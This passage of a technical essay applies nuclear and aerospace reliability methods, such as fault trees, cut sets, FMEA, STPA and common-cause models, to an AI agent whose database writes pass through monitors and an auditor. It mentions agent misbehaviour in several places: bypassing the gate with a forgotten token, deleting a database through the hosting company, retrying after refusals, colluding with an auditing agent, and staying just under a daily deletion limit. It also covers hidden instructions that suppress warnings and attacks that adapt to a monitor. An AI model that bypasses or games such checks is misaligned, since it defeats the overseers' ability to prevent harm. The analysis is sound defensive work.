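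4. The control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless another approach is as safe.

The third point gives applicants more freedom than a rule requiring a different backup for every digital system. The backup can perform a different function, and it can be manual if the operators have enough time. It doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, as long as it is reliable enough and unlikely to fail from the same cause.

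An applicant can also build diversity into the digital system, so that staff need not consider a particular common-cause failure any further. To qualify, each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts can't share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could defeat the function. They also can't share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect them all, and the plant must test each part periodically. The rule about tools is easy to overlook in software, where one deployment script often installs every part.

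Testing can replace diversity only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This is feasible for very simple devices but not for a language model, since even a device with 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, not counting the different sequences in which they can occur.

If a minor system connects to an important one, staff assess the minor system by the methods they use for the important one. The database's owners could apply the same rule to any reporting tool that connects to the gate.

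Other parts of the US framework are changing. The NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for reactor safety systems. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a US think tank, listed the final rule for 30 October 2026. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the regulator also wants to remove wording that plant owners may have read as a ban on digital replacements for reactor protection systems. That draft revises separate guidance on upgrades and does not change the four points.

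### What a monitor needs and what an auditor needs

A monitor has to be independent of the worker it checks and of any other monitor whose mistakes it should catch. It can rely on the arbiter, since the monitor's verdict has no effect unless the arbiter acts on it. A monitor usually has to return a verdict within seconds, so it often runs at the same site and under the same managers as the worker. The main danger is that whatever misleads the worker also misleads the monitor, or that the worker can influence the verdict.

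An auditor has to be independent of the worker, the monitors and the arbiter, and of the people who run them, because engineers have a reason to stay quiet about their own mistakes. An auditor has more time than a monitor, so it can share a power supply with the gate if a short delay still leaves time to undo a harmful change. But the parts under audit must not be able to alter the auditor's evidence, and that evidence has to cover the events the auditor is looking for.

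The second condition is why an auditor that reads only the gate's log can't find a bypass. The gate records only the proposals it receives, and a change made with a forgotten token never reaches it, so even an accurate, untampered log contains no trace of the change. For bypasses, the fault tree therefore has to set the auditor's chance of failure to 1, not the 0.05 in the example.

Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same distinction between the integrity of a record and its coverage. They cite a company that takes digital fingerprints of public web pages and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its program might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the program had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Even a signed fingerprint that is impossible to forge provides no evidence about the part of a page that the program didn't read.

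Their remedy is to attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation finished, what set of events or items it came from, and what it left out and why. For the gate's log, the second fact would be "requests received by the gate", so an auditor could see at once that the log can't support a claim about all changes to the database.

The database's log would show a bypass, but that log could disappear if an agent deleted the whole database through the hosting company, as one did at PocketOS. So the auditor also needs the hosting company's record of commands, and copies of the database's log in an account that the agent and the gate can't reach.

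The auditor should also compare the list of approved credentials with those that actually exist. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest checking an agent's declared access against the systems that issue identities and store secret keys. An unexpected write credential in those systems reveals a bypass before anyone uses it.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. The protocol that Ghanem and Al-Bander published in September 2026 grades it from 0 to 3 on three scales, including "principal" (who controls the auditor) and "substrate" (the technical parts that the auditor and the audited system depend on).

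| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
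| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from verified software on secure hardware, which also prevent the provider from inventing entries |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it uses the audited company's AI model to read the agent's own reports. The argument for taking the minimum is that one weakness is enough for someone to obtain an undeserved clean report. A captured auditor will sign any report, an identical model has the same blind spots, and altered records can support any conclusion.

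The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and their access, maps who controls and pays each party, compares the technical parts, and grades every record that the conclusion depends on. The auditor then tests the agent. A named person decides on the opinion, and the report gives all three grades alongside it. AI can collect evidence but can't issue the opinion. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

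Suppose the owners' own staff run the database's auditor, a program that uses another supplier's model and tools and reads ordinary logs. It gets 1 for who runs it, 2 for its model and tools, and 1 for the logs it reads, so the result is the lowest grade, 1. Hiring an outside firm to run it would raise only the first grade, and the result would still be 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what their model implies for an agent that checks invoices. They considered four faults: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a new payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret cooperation between the agent and the auditing agent. These are some of the results:

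| Audit | Grades | Overall | Chance of reporting the fault it handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different AI and a fixed-rule check, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different model family, witnessed records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

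These percentages follow from assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, and not from measurements of real audits. The model gives 5.9% for the two faults that the first audit can detect, but reasonable changes to two of the assumed values move this anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 0% for the other two faults is less sensitive, because the model assumes that they leave no usable trace in ordinary logs. Even a fully independent auditor could not find them under that assumption, which is a good reason to improve the evidence first.

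The last two rows are also a reason not to use the minimum alone. The internal team gets the lower overall grade but does better in the model, because a 2 on one scale isn't equivalent to a 2 on another. Readers therefore need all three grades. They also need the auditor's rate of false findings. The model leaves this out, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would score very well.

### Letting the safety layer use the AI's output

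Strict separation makes a safety layer more cautious because it limits the information the layer has. For example, a self-driving car may have a verified laser-based detector that brakes when the machine-learning layer misses an obstacle. The detector has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, a design from May 2026, lets the detector use lane positions from the machine-learning layer.

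Whether this is safe depends on how information flows between the borrowed function and the one that the safety layer checks, here the machine-learning layer's obstacle detector:

- An independent function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives anything from it. Lane detection is the paper's example, and the safety layer may use it.
- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector, as image preprocessing might. A fault there could mislead both the detector and the layer that checks it, so the design forbids its use.
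- A downstream function uses the obstacle detector's output, as a route planner does. Feeding its results to the safety layer would create a loop, which the proof doesn't cover, so the design excludes this too.

With an independent function, the safety layer still catches every missed obstacle that the original design would have caught, if lane detection is correct. The guarantee also requires working sensors and brakes, a speed low enough to stop in time, and obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

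The paper defends the condition on lane detection by comparing it to brakes. A car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, just as it would be if the brakes failed. This is only partly convincing, because the paper's own formulas show an added risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, $f_2$ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe action is then

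$$\text{strict separation: } f_1 \qquad \text{shared lanes: } f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, sharing raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 without any safety layer. The paper calls the increase marginal, but it is marginal only if lane faults rarely mislead the safety layer or rarely coincide with missed obstacles.

Two functions that meet the definition of independence may well fail together, because the definition rules out a path between them but allows both to depend on the same earlier component. In the paper's test, a single neural network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and laser data. A fault in a shared part of that network could corrupt both outputs and reach the safety layer through the lane output. The design would forbid the safety layer from using that shared part directly, so a cautious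 designer should also reject functions that depend on it.

In a small simulation with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in 1 of 10 runs under strict separation and in 7 of 10 with shared lane information, without a collision in either case. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped every time under both designs, but always hit the obstacle when the machine-learning layer ran alone. Lane detection worked throughout, so the runs measured the benefit of sharing but not the added risk.

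The safety layer can also send information to the planner. When it rejects a plan, it can send the obstacle's location, check the revised plan, and brake only if that plan fails too. With this method, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulation. The proof holds however unreliable the planner is, because the safety layer checks every plan, but it requires that the safety layer never approve an unsafe one.

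The database's monitors don't meet that requirement. If the gate explains each refusal and the agent tries again, every attempt is another chance for both monitors to miss the harm. At 1 miss in 100 and with independent attempts, five tries give

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

or nearly five times the risk of a single try. The gate can still give reasons, but it should pass the case to a person after one or two refusals. The rule check also shouldn't relax its limits because the agent has labelled a table as test data, since the misunderstanding behind a harmful proposal could also have produced the label. It can look the table up in a list that the owners maintain and the agent can't edit.

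## Drawing and calculating the fault tree

Once engineers know what the layers share, they have to work out which combinations of failures cause a lasting loss and how likely those combinations are. Fault tree analysis does this by tracing the loss back to its causes. American missile and aerospace engineers developed the method in the early 1960s. The classic guide is *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which grew out of a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

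### Naming the top event

The description of the top event should state what goes wrong and when. In the example, the top event is a harmful change that nobody undoes in time. "Database failure" would be too broad, because it covers outages, leaks and slow answers as well as damage, while "the agent empties the orders table during a backup" would be too narrow to include most of the ways to lose data.

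A few well-chosen top events can cover a large system. Vesely and colleagues report that the engineers who analysed the Minuteman missile covered the whole system with only three trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor.

The same parts produce a different tree for a different top event. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the guide, shows this with two valves on one pipe. Either valve can stop the flow by sticking shut, but unwanted flow occurs only if both let fluid through. Similarly, both of the database's monitors have to err to approve a harmful proposal, while either one can block a harmless proposal by mistake. The owners therefore need a second tree for outages.

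### Tracing the immediate causes

Two symbols, which engineers call logic gates, connect the events in a tree. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. These logic gates are unrelated to the gate that guards the database.

At each event, the analyst asks only for the immediate causes. It is tempting to jump from "a harmful change reaches the database" straight to "both monitors approved it", but that skips a gate that releases a blocked proposal, and it skips the bypass. Going one step at a time gives this:

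1. The top event happens if a harmful change reaches the database AND the auditor fails to catch it in time.
2. A harmful change reaches the database if the gate releases it OR it takes a bypass.
3. The gate releases it if both monitors approve OR the gate overrides a monitor that blocked it.
4. Both monitors approve if the rule check misses the harm AND the judge misses it.

Vesely and colleagues add a "no miracles" rule, which means the analyst can't assume that a lucky breakdown will interrupt the accident, such as the database happening to be offline when the harmful deletion arrives. But if a part would stop the accident by working normally, the tree has to include that part's failure, which is why it includes the auditor's.

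The analyst extends the tree down to basic events, which are causes whose probability someone can estimate. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts more often make a tree too detailed than not detailed enough. A valve, for example, has over a hundred parts, and most of them have little or no failure data. In the database tree, "the judge approves a harmful proposal" can stay a single event, because the owners can test how often it happens. They should add more detail only where it would reveal something that two branches share, such as a power supply.

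### Finding basic events from below

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. The engineer takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and works out what each would do to the whole system. For the database, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Does it belong in this tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Approves a harmful proposal | The judge becomes the only barrier before the gate | Yes |
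| Rule check | Blocks a harmless proposal | Work stops | No, in the outage tree |
| Judge | Gives no answer | The gate counts it as a refusal | No, in the outage tree |
| Gate | Releases a blocked proposal | A harmful change reaches the database | Yes |
| Gate | Crashes | No changes get through | Only if restoring old data depends on the gate |
| Auditor | Misses a harmful change | The change becomes permanent | Yes |

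It matters which way a part fails. Vesely and colleagues take two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a 0.001 chance of failing. If the system needs only one of them, and they fail independently, multiplication gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing both. But 5% of the failures are short circuits, and a short circuit in either amplifier disables the whole system. Another 5% have unclear effects, which a cautious engineer counts as equally serious. The chance that a single failure disables the system is then

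$$2 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$$

or 200 times the first estimate.

An FMEA supplies candidates for the basic events and can expose omissions in a finished tree. But Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that engineers can't build the tree by joining FMEAs together, because an FMEA doesn't show how its causes combine or overlap. The database list also has no row for the bypass. An engineer who goes through the parts one by one may miss it, because a forgotten token is not a broken component. Asking how else a change could reach the database leads directly to the bypass.

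### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

The next step is to turn the tree into algebra. Let $R$ stand for a miss by the rule check, $J$ for a miss by the judge, $G$ for a wrongful release by the gate, $B$ for a bypass and $A$ for a failure by the auditor. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the top event $T$ is

$$T = (R \cdot J + G + B) \cdot A = R \cdot J \cdot A + G \cdot A + B \cdot A$$

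Each term on the right is a minimal cut set. If the failures are independent, the probability of each set is the product of the probabilities of its failures.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors miss the harm and the auditor fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| The gate overrides a monitor and the auditor fails | 0.0001 × 0.05 | 0.000005 |
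| The change takes a bypass and the auditor fails | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Total | | 0.000555 |

The total is about 0.00056. Adding the rows double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, so the exact answer is slightly lower, at 0.000554. Such a sum is normally accurate to within about 10% when the probabilities are below 0.1, and any error makes the total too high.

At 100 harmful proposals a year, the owners could expect one lasting loss in about 18 years. Their target was 0.001 losses per proposal, or one loss in ten years, so the design meets it on these figures. The margin is thin and would disappear if the auditor failed on 9% of harmful changes instead of 5%. A cause shared by the two monitors would also add a cut set that this calculation leaves out.

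Five basic events are easy to handle on paper, but real trees can be much larger. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets. SAPHIRE, the program the US nuclear regulator uses, removes any cut set that contains a smaller one and can also drop cut sets whose probability is below a limit the user chooses. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2006) describe the procedure in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference*.

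### An auditor who reads the wrong log

Now suppose that the auditor reads only the gate's log, which has no record of bypasses. The auditor then misses a harmful change either by making a mistake or because the change bypassed the gate. The event $B$ appears in both halves of the tree:

$$T = (R \cdot J + G + B) \cdot (A + B)$$

Multiplying this out gives six terms:

$$R \cdot J \cdot A + R \cdot J \cdot B + G \cdot A + G \cdot B + B \cdot A + B \cdot B$$

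Two rules of Boolean algebra shorten the list. $B \cdot B$ is just $B$, since a bypass doesn't have to happen twice. And once $B$ alone is enough to cause the loss, every longer term that contains $B$ is redundant. That leaves

$$T = B + R \cdot J \cdot A + G \cdot A$$

with a total of

$$0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.000005 = 0.001505$$

The bypass is now a cut set of one event. The expected time between losses falls from 18 years to less than seven, so the design misses its target even though every component is as reliable as before. The design would also break a single-failure rule like the one for large aircraft, which an engineer can check from the list of cut sets without knowing any probabilities.

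Skipping the algebra would hide the effect of the shared bypass. The chance that a harmful change reaches the database is about 0.0111, and the chance that the auditor misses a change for either reason appears to be 0.051. Multiplying them gives 0.00057, almost the same as with the better log. That answer is wrong because it treats the bypass as two unrelated events, one in each half of the tree.

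### Which repair helps most

Importance measures rank the basic events. *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the total probability that comes from cut sets containing the event. *Risk achievement worth* measures how much the total would rise if the event were certain to happen. It can be expressed as a difference or, as in the table below, a ratio. The Fussell–Vesely shares add up to more than 100% because one cut set can contain several events.

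| Basic event | Share, auditor reads database's log | Rise if certain | Share, auditor reads only gate's log | Rise if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check misses | 90% | 9 times | 33% | 4 times |
| Judge misses | 90% | 9 times | 33% | 4 times |
| Gate overrides a monitor | 0.9% | 90 times | 0.3% | 34 times |
| Bypass | 9% | 90 times | 66% | 664 times |
| Auditor makes a mistake | 100% | 20 times | 34% | 7 times |

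The gate shows how the two measures differ. It contributes less than 1% of the risk in either design, so improving it further would achieve little. But if an update broke it so that it released everything, the risk would rise 34-fold or 90-fold, depending on the design. The owners should therefore leave the gate's logic alone and guard it against changes.

The Fussell–Vesely share also predicts the value of a repair. Halving an event's probability lowers the total by half that event's share. For the design whose auditor reads only the gate's log, the options compare like this:

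| Repair | New total |
|---|---|
| Halve the gate's wrongful releases | 0.00150 |
| Halve the judge's misses | 0.00126 |
| Halve the auditor's mistakes | 0.00125 |
| Halve the bypasses | 0.00101 |
| Let the auditor read the database's own log | 0.00056 |

Only the last repair meets the target, and it is probably one of the cheapest. Even a perfect auditor would leave a risk of 0.001 from the bypass alone if it had the wrong log. Once the log is fixed, the ranking of repairs changes. Halving the auditor's mistakes would then bring the total to 0.00028, and halving either monitor's misses would bring it to 0.00031, but halving the bypasses would barely reduce it.

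Such rankings are often more trustworthy than the total. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the risk, and that the differences were so large that the precision of the data hardly mattered. In the example with the better log, the gate could override monitors ten times as often as the owners think and still account for less than a tenth of the risk.

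### Order and timing

An ordinary fault tree records which failures happen but not when. Suppose the database has a standby gate and a switch that brings it into service. If the switch breaks before the main gate fails, service stops. If the main gate fails first, the standby is already running when the switch breaks, so service continues. A tree that joins the two failures with AND counts both sequences as an outage. When each failure is rare and equally likely at any time, the harmful order accounts for about half the cases, so the tree gives about twice the true risk from this combination.

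Dynamic fault trees add symbols for the order of events, for spares, and for parts that stop working when another part does. Engineers calculate the result by converting the tree into a Markov model, which lists the states the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. These models describe sequences well but quickly become large, and Stamatelatos and colleagues call building them tedious and error-prone.

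The auditor's 0.05 chance of failure has a problem of this kind. If the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours, the auditor must act within that time, and a busy weekend could make the chance of failure much higher than 0.05. A dynamic model could calculate this chance from how fast the auditor works and how long the company keeps the data.

### Accidents in which nothing has failed

Suppose one monitor allows the number of customer records to fall by at most 1% a day, and the agent, told to reduce storage costs, deletes just under 1% every day. The rule check and the judge approve each proposal, as their instructions require. After 100 days about 63% of the records are gone, even though every component has worked as specified.

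Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for accidents of this sort. It treats safety as a problem of control. For each command that one part can give another, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the command:

- doesn't come when it should
- comes when it shouldn't
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops too soon or goes on too long.

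Applying the last question to deletions would show that they need a monthly limit as well as a daily one. Applying the second question to the auditor's power to restore a snapshot would show that restoring one can erase legitimate orders placed since it was taken.

Defenders of fault trees can reply that the method never required anything to be broken. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure, in which a component can't do its job, from a fault, which also covers a component that works properly at the wrong time. One of their examples is a drawbridge that opens because its attendant gave the order too soon. In another, from the American Civil War, a general sent three successive versions of an order by three messengers, who all arrived but in the wrong sequence, which affected the battle. A fault tree can include events like these, and it could include a hundred days of small deletions.

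That answers the objection to the notation, but it doesn't help an analyst who never thinks of the slow deletion. STPA's questions make the analyst more likely to think of it. But STPA gives no probabilities, as Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, so the owners can't use it to decide whether to spend their money on the auditor or the judge. It makes sense to search with STPA first and then add the findings to the tree.

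### An opponent who chooses the path

The bypass probability of 0.001 describes how often a harmful change happens to take another route. An attacker who has found a forgotten token, or an agent that has learned that the token works, will use it every time. The probability of a bypass is then 1, and the chance of a lasting loss rises to 0.05 if the auditor reads the database's log, or to 1 if the auditor reads only the gate's log.

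The bypass's risk achievement worth is based on these figures, so it is a better guide to deliberate attacks than the Fussell–Vesely share. With the better log, the bypass contributes only 9% of the accidental risk, but an attacker would look for it first. The monitors' miss rates can't be treated as fixed either. Attacks on Kairos, for example, succeeded about three times as often once the attacker adapted to it.

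Security engineers use attack trees to analyze deliberate attacks. These look much like fault trees, but the analyst asks how hard each path would be for the attacker and whether the defenders would notice, and assumes that the attacker will take the easiest path. For the database, that means closing the bypass even though it ranks low in the accident figures.

### Causes nobody thought of

A fault tree contains only the causes that its analysts considered credible. Vesely and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which designers count only events with a probability of 0.001 or more. They duplicate the parts involved and calculate a new risk of one in a million. But they have ignored events with a probability of 0.0001, which now dominate, so the system is about 100 times less safe than they believe. When a calculation produces a figure like $10^{-16}$, the system will almost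 certainly fail in some way that isn't in the tree.

The database calculation is just as vulnerable to a missing cause. If one that the auditor couldn't detect had a probability of 0.001, the total would nearly triple, from 0.00056 to 0.0016. Engineers look for such causes in incident reports, in an FMEA by people who didn't draw the tree, and in tests on the running system, but none of these can prove that the list is complete.

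Vesely and colleagues say that if every cut set contains at least two events, as in the database design with the better log, hidden dependence between the events can make the true risk much higher than the calculated risk. They recommend using the calculated risk to compare designs rather than as a prediction.

The defenders can also point to NASA's history. Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of a successful mission was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from making such calculations, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that fault trees and related methods have since revealed weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed, particularly combinations of common and nearly harmless events. They are advocates of these methods and don't say how many such weaknesses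 were found. But the database has such a combination, since a leftover token and an auditor with the wrong log both look minor until someone draws the tree.

### Scoring failure paths in AI agents

Karim and colleagues try to attach numbers to failures in AI agents. They describe a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and timing. At each layer the path involves one of five kinds of fault, such as corruption or delay. In one of their two examples, a corrupted record misleads a bank's loan-processing agent, a late review fails to stop the error, and it spreads to the bank's dealings with customers. Each path then gets a score:

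$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{frequency} \times \text{reachability} \times \text{exploitability} \times \text{severity} \times \text{amplification}}{\text{control effectiveness}}$$

Reachability is how exposed the path is, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. The best idea is the denominator, control effectiveness, which is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. Both chances come from a Markov model, whereas experts often rate controls on an informal scale. The auditor in the database example would score 20, which is also its risk achievement worth with the better log. The Markov model adds timing, which an ordinary fault tree lacks.

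The results are weak evidence about real agents because the inputs are assumed. The other example, a warehouse robot, scores about 2.56 million and the bank's agent about 0.97 million, a ratio of 2.65. The assumed values for severity and amplification alone produce a ratio of 2.64, so the elaborate model of the controls has almost no effect on the comparison. A simulation of 5,000 runs per case gave similar averages, but it used the same assumptions. The accompanying theorem proves only that a path has a well-defined score if all its inputs are well defined.

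Karim and colleagues say that the scores aren't calibrated to real losses and are useful only for comparison, and that the formula treats its factors as independent. A more basic limitation for layered systems is that each score follows a single path. In the database example, the most likely loss occurs only if two monitors and an auditor all fail on the same change, and the method has no equivalent of an AND gate to combine these failures.

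Comparing controls within one system is more useful. When the researchers weakened one control at a time, slower response and poorer detection raised the robot's score most, while poorer detection raised the bank agent's score most. Owners with measured rates for their own system could run the same test to decide which control to improve first.

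## Putting a number on common-cause failure

The fault tree's total of 0.00056 comes from multiplying the two monitors' miss rates, which is correct only if the monitors fail independently. Once the engineers know what the monitors share, they can add the shared cause to the tree as an event of its own. Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall described the usual procedure in 1998, in a guide for the US nuclear regulator known as NUREG/CR-5485. In outline, the analyst has to:

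1. Choose the groups of components that one cause could disable together.
2. Replace each component's basic event with two kinds of failure joined by OR: its independent failure, and the shared failures that include it.
3. Estimate the probabilities of the shared failures.
4. Recalculate the tree.
5. Review the cut sets that now dominate, and improve the estimates behind them.

### Choosing the groups

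A group usually contains the redundant components of one system, such as a reactor's emergency diesel generators. According to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the US standard for nuclear risk models lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors for analysts to consider. Analysts have no guidance on how to weigh these factors, so they have relied on experience. To avoid underestimating the danger, they sometimes put the same component in several groups, which can count a shared cause more than once. The models for one plant had seven groups for five generators. The NRC proposes a simpler rule, under which redundant components belong in one group if analysts use the same failure data for all of them.

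In the database example, the rule check and the judge form a group. The auditor stays outside the group for now, assuming that whatever misleads the monitors does not also mislead the auditor.

### The beta factor

The simplest model has one parameter. If each component fails with probability $Q$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures come from a shared cause, then

$$Q_{\text{shared}} = \beta Q \qquad Q_{\text{independent}} = (1-\beta)Q$$

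The model assumes that all the components have the same $Q$ and that a shared cause always disables the whole group. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that both monitors miss a harmful proposal is approximately

$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 = 0.01 + 0.09^2 = 0.0181$$

Each monitor misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful proposals. The shared cause makes both miss the same 10. Each monitor's other 90 misses are independent, and they overlap on about 8 proposals. So about 18 proposals get past both monitors, compared with 10 if all misses were independent, even though each monitor's miss rate is the same in both cases.

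The first cut set in the tree now splits in two:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause defeats both monitors and the auditor fails | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Both monitors miss the harm independently and the auditor fails | 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.05 | 0.000405 |
| The gate overrides a monitor and the auditor fails | 0.0001 × 0.05 | 0.000005 |
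| The change takes a bypass and the auditor fails | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Total | | 0.00096 |

The owners can now expect a lasting loss about every 10 years instead of every 18. That still meets the target of 0.001, but only just, and the result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured:

| Beta factor | Both monitors miss | Lasting loss per harmful proposal | Years between losses |
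|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.00056 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 0.0140 | 0.00076 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 0.00096 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.0349 | 0.0018 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0051 | 2 |

The design misses its target once beta reaches about 0.11.

Step 5 of the procedure is a reason to examine the first cut set, which now makes up just over half of the total, and to re-examine the auditor. If one in ten of the shared misses also misled the auditor, perhaps because it uses the same language model as the judge, the total would rise to about 0.0019. A cause that defeats both prevention and recovery is much worse than one that defeats only the two monitors, so the owners should decide whether the auditor belongs in the group before they refine beta.

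### Why a third similar check adds so little

Suppose the owners add a third check that is exposed to the same shared cause. With $n$ such checks, the chance that all of them miss is about

$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

| Similar checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
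| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The joint miss rate can't fall below the shared part, 0.01, however many checks the owners add. A third check is worthwhile because it lowers the chance of a lasting loss from 0.00096 to 0.00059. A fourth would barely lower it further, and since any check can block a proposal, each one adds false alarms. With these numbers, any number of similar checks would protect the database no better than two independent ones.

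The limit applies only to checks that share the cause. A third check that works differently, such as a trial run on a copy of the database, may catch some of the 10 proposals that the other two both miss.

### Causes that disable only part of a group

With three or more components, the beta factor is often too pessimistic, because a shared cause may disable two and spare the third. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for this. Beta is now the chance that a component's failure comes from a cause shared with at least one other component, and gamma is the chance that such a cause disables at least two others. For three components,

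$$Q_1 = (1-\beta)Q \qquad Q_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(1-\gamma)Q \qquad Q_3 = \beta\gamma Q$$

where $Q_1$ is the independent failure of one component, $Q_2$ the shared failure of one particular pair, and $Q_3$ the shared failure of all three. The half is there because each component belongs to two pairs. A fourth component would need a third letter, delta.

If beta is 0.1 and gamma is 0.5, a single cause defeats all three of the database's checks on 0.005 of harmful proposals. Other combinations of failures raise the fraction that all three miss to about 0.0064, compared with 0.0107 under the beta-factor model. The limit is lower but still exists. If gamma is 1, the two models are identical.

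The alpha factor model starts from counts of events, which makes it easier to estimate from records. If $n_k$ is the number of events in which exactly $k$ components of a group of $m$ failed, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, by Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), gives the formula that turns these fractions into probabilities for the tree:

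$$Q_k = \frac{k}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}} \times \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 + \dots + m\alpha_m} \times Q$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the other components that fail with a given one. Like the other two models, this one assumes that every component in the group has the same $Q$.

Alpha and beta are easy to confuse. Suppose a plant with pairs of pumps records 19 failure events, 18 in which one pump failed and one in which both failed from a shared cause. Alpha for pairs is the fraction of events in which both pumps failed, which is 1/19, or 0.053. Beta is the fraction of failed pumps that failed from a shared cause, which is 2/20, or 0.1. Entering alpha as beta would nearly halve the estimated risk of shared failure.

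The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's own analysts, covers all three models.

### What the nuclear record contains

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, reported in July 2026 how quickly the number of new entries has fallen:

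| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the yearly rate still fell by 90%. In a complete failure, the shared cause disabled every component in the group.

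This is good news about the plants, but it doesn't show that their beta factors have fallen. Beta and alpha are ratios, so they would stay the same if single failures became rarer at the same pace.

The laboratory starts with an initial estimate (the prior) based on a broad set of past failures, then adjusts it with 15 years of more specific data. Suppose the prior carries the weight of 50 failure events, one of them shared, for an estimate of 0.02. After 1,000 new events with five shared failures, the estimate is 6/1,050, or 0.006, which is largely determined by the new data. After only ten new events with no shared failure, it is 1/60, or 0.017, which is still close to the prior.

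At the latest rate, a 15-year window would contain a total of about 50 common-cause events across every kind of pump, valve, strainer and generator in the country. Ma and colleagues think meaningful estimates may need a new method. Using older data would enlarge the sample but include equipment that the plants may have since repaired or replaced, and pooling more types of equipment would hide the differences between them.

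The fraction of failures that are shared is harder to estimate for more reliable equipment. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of failures are shared, an analyst needs to see about 300 failures in a row without a shared one, and a component that rarely fails may never fail that many times.

### Separating the causes

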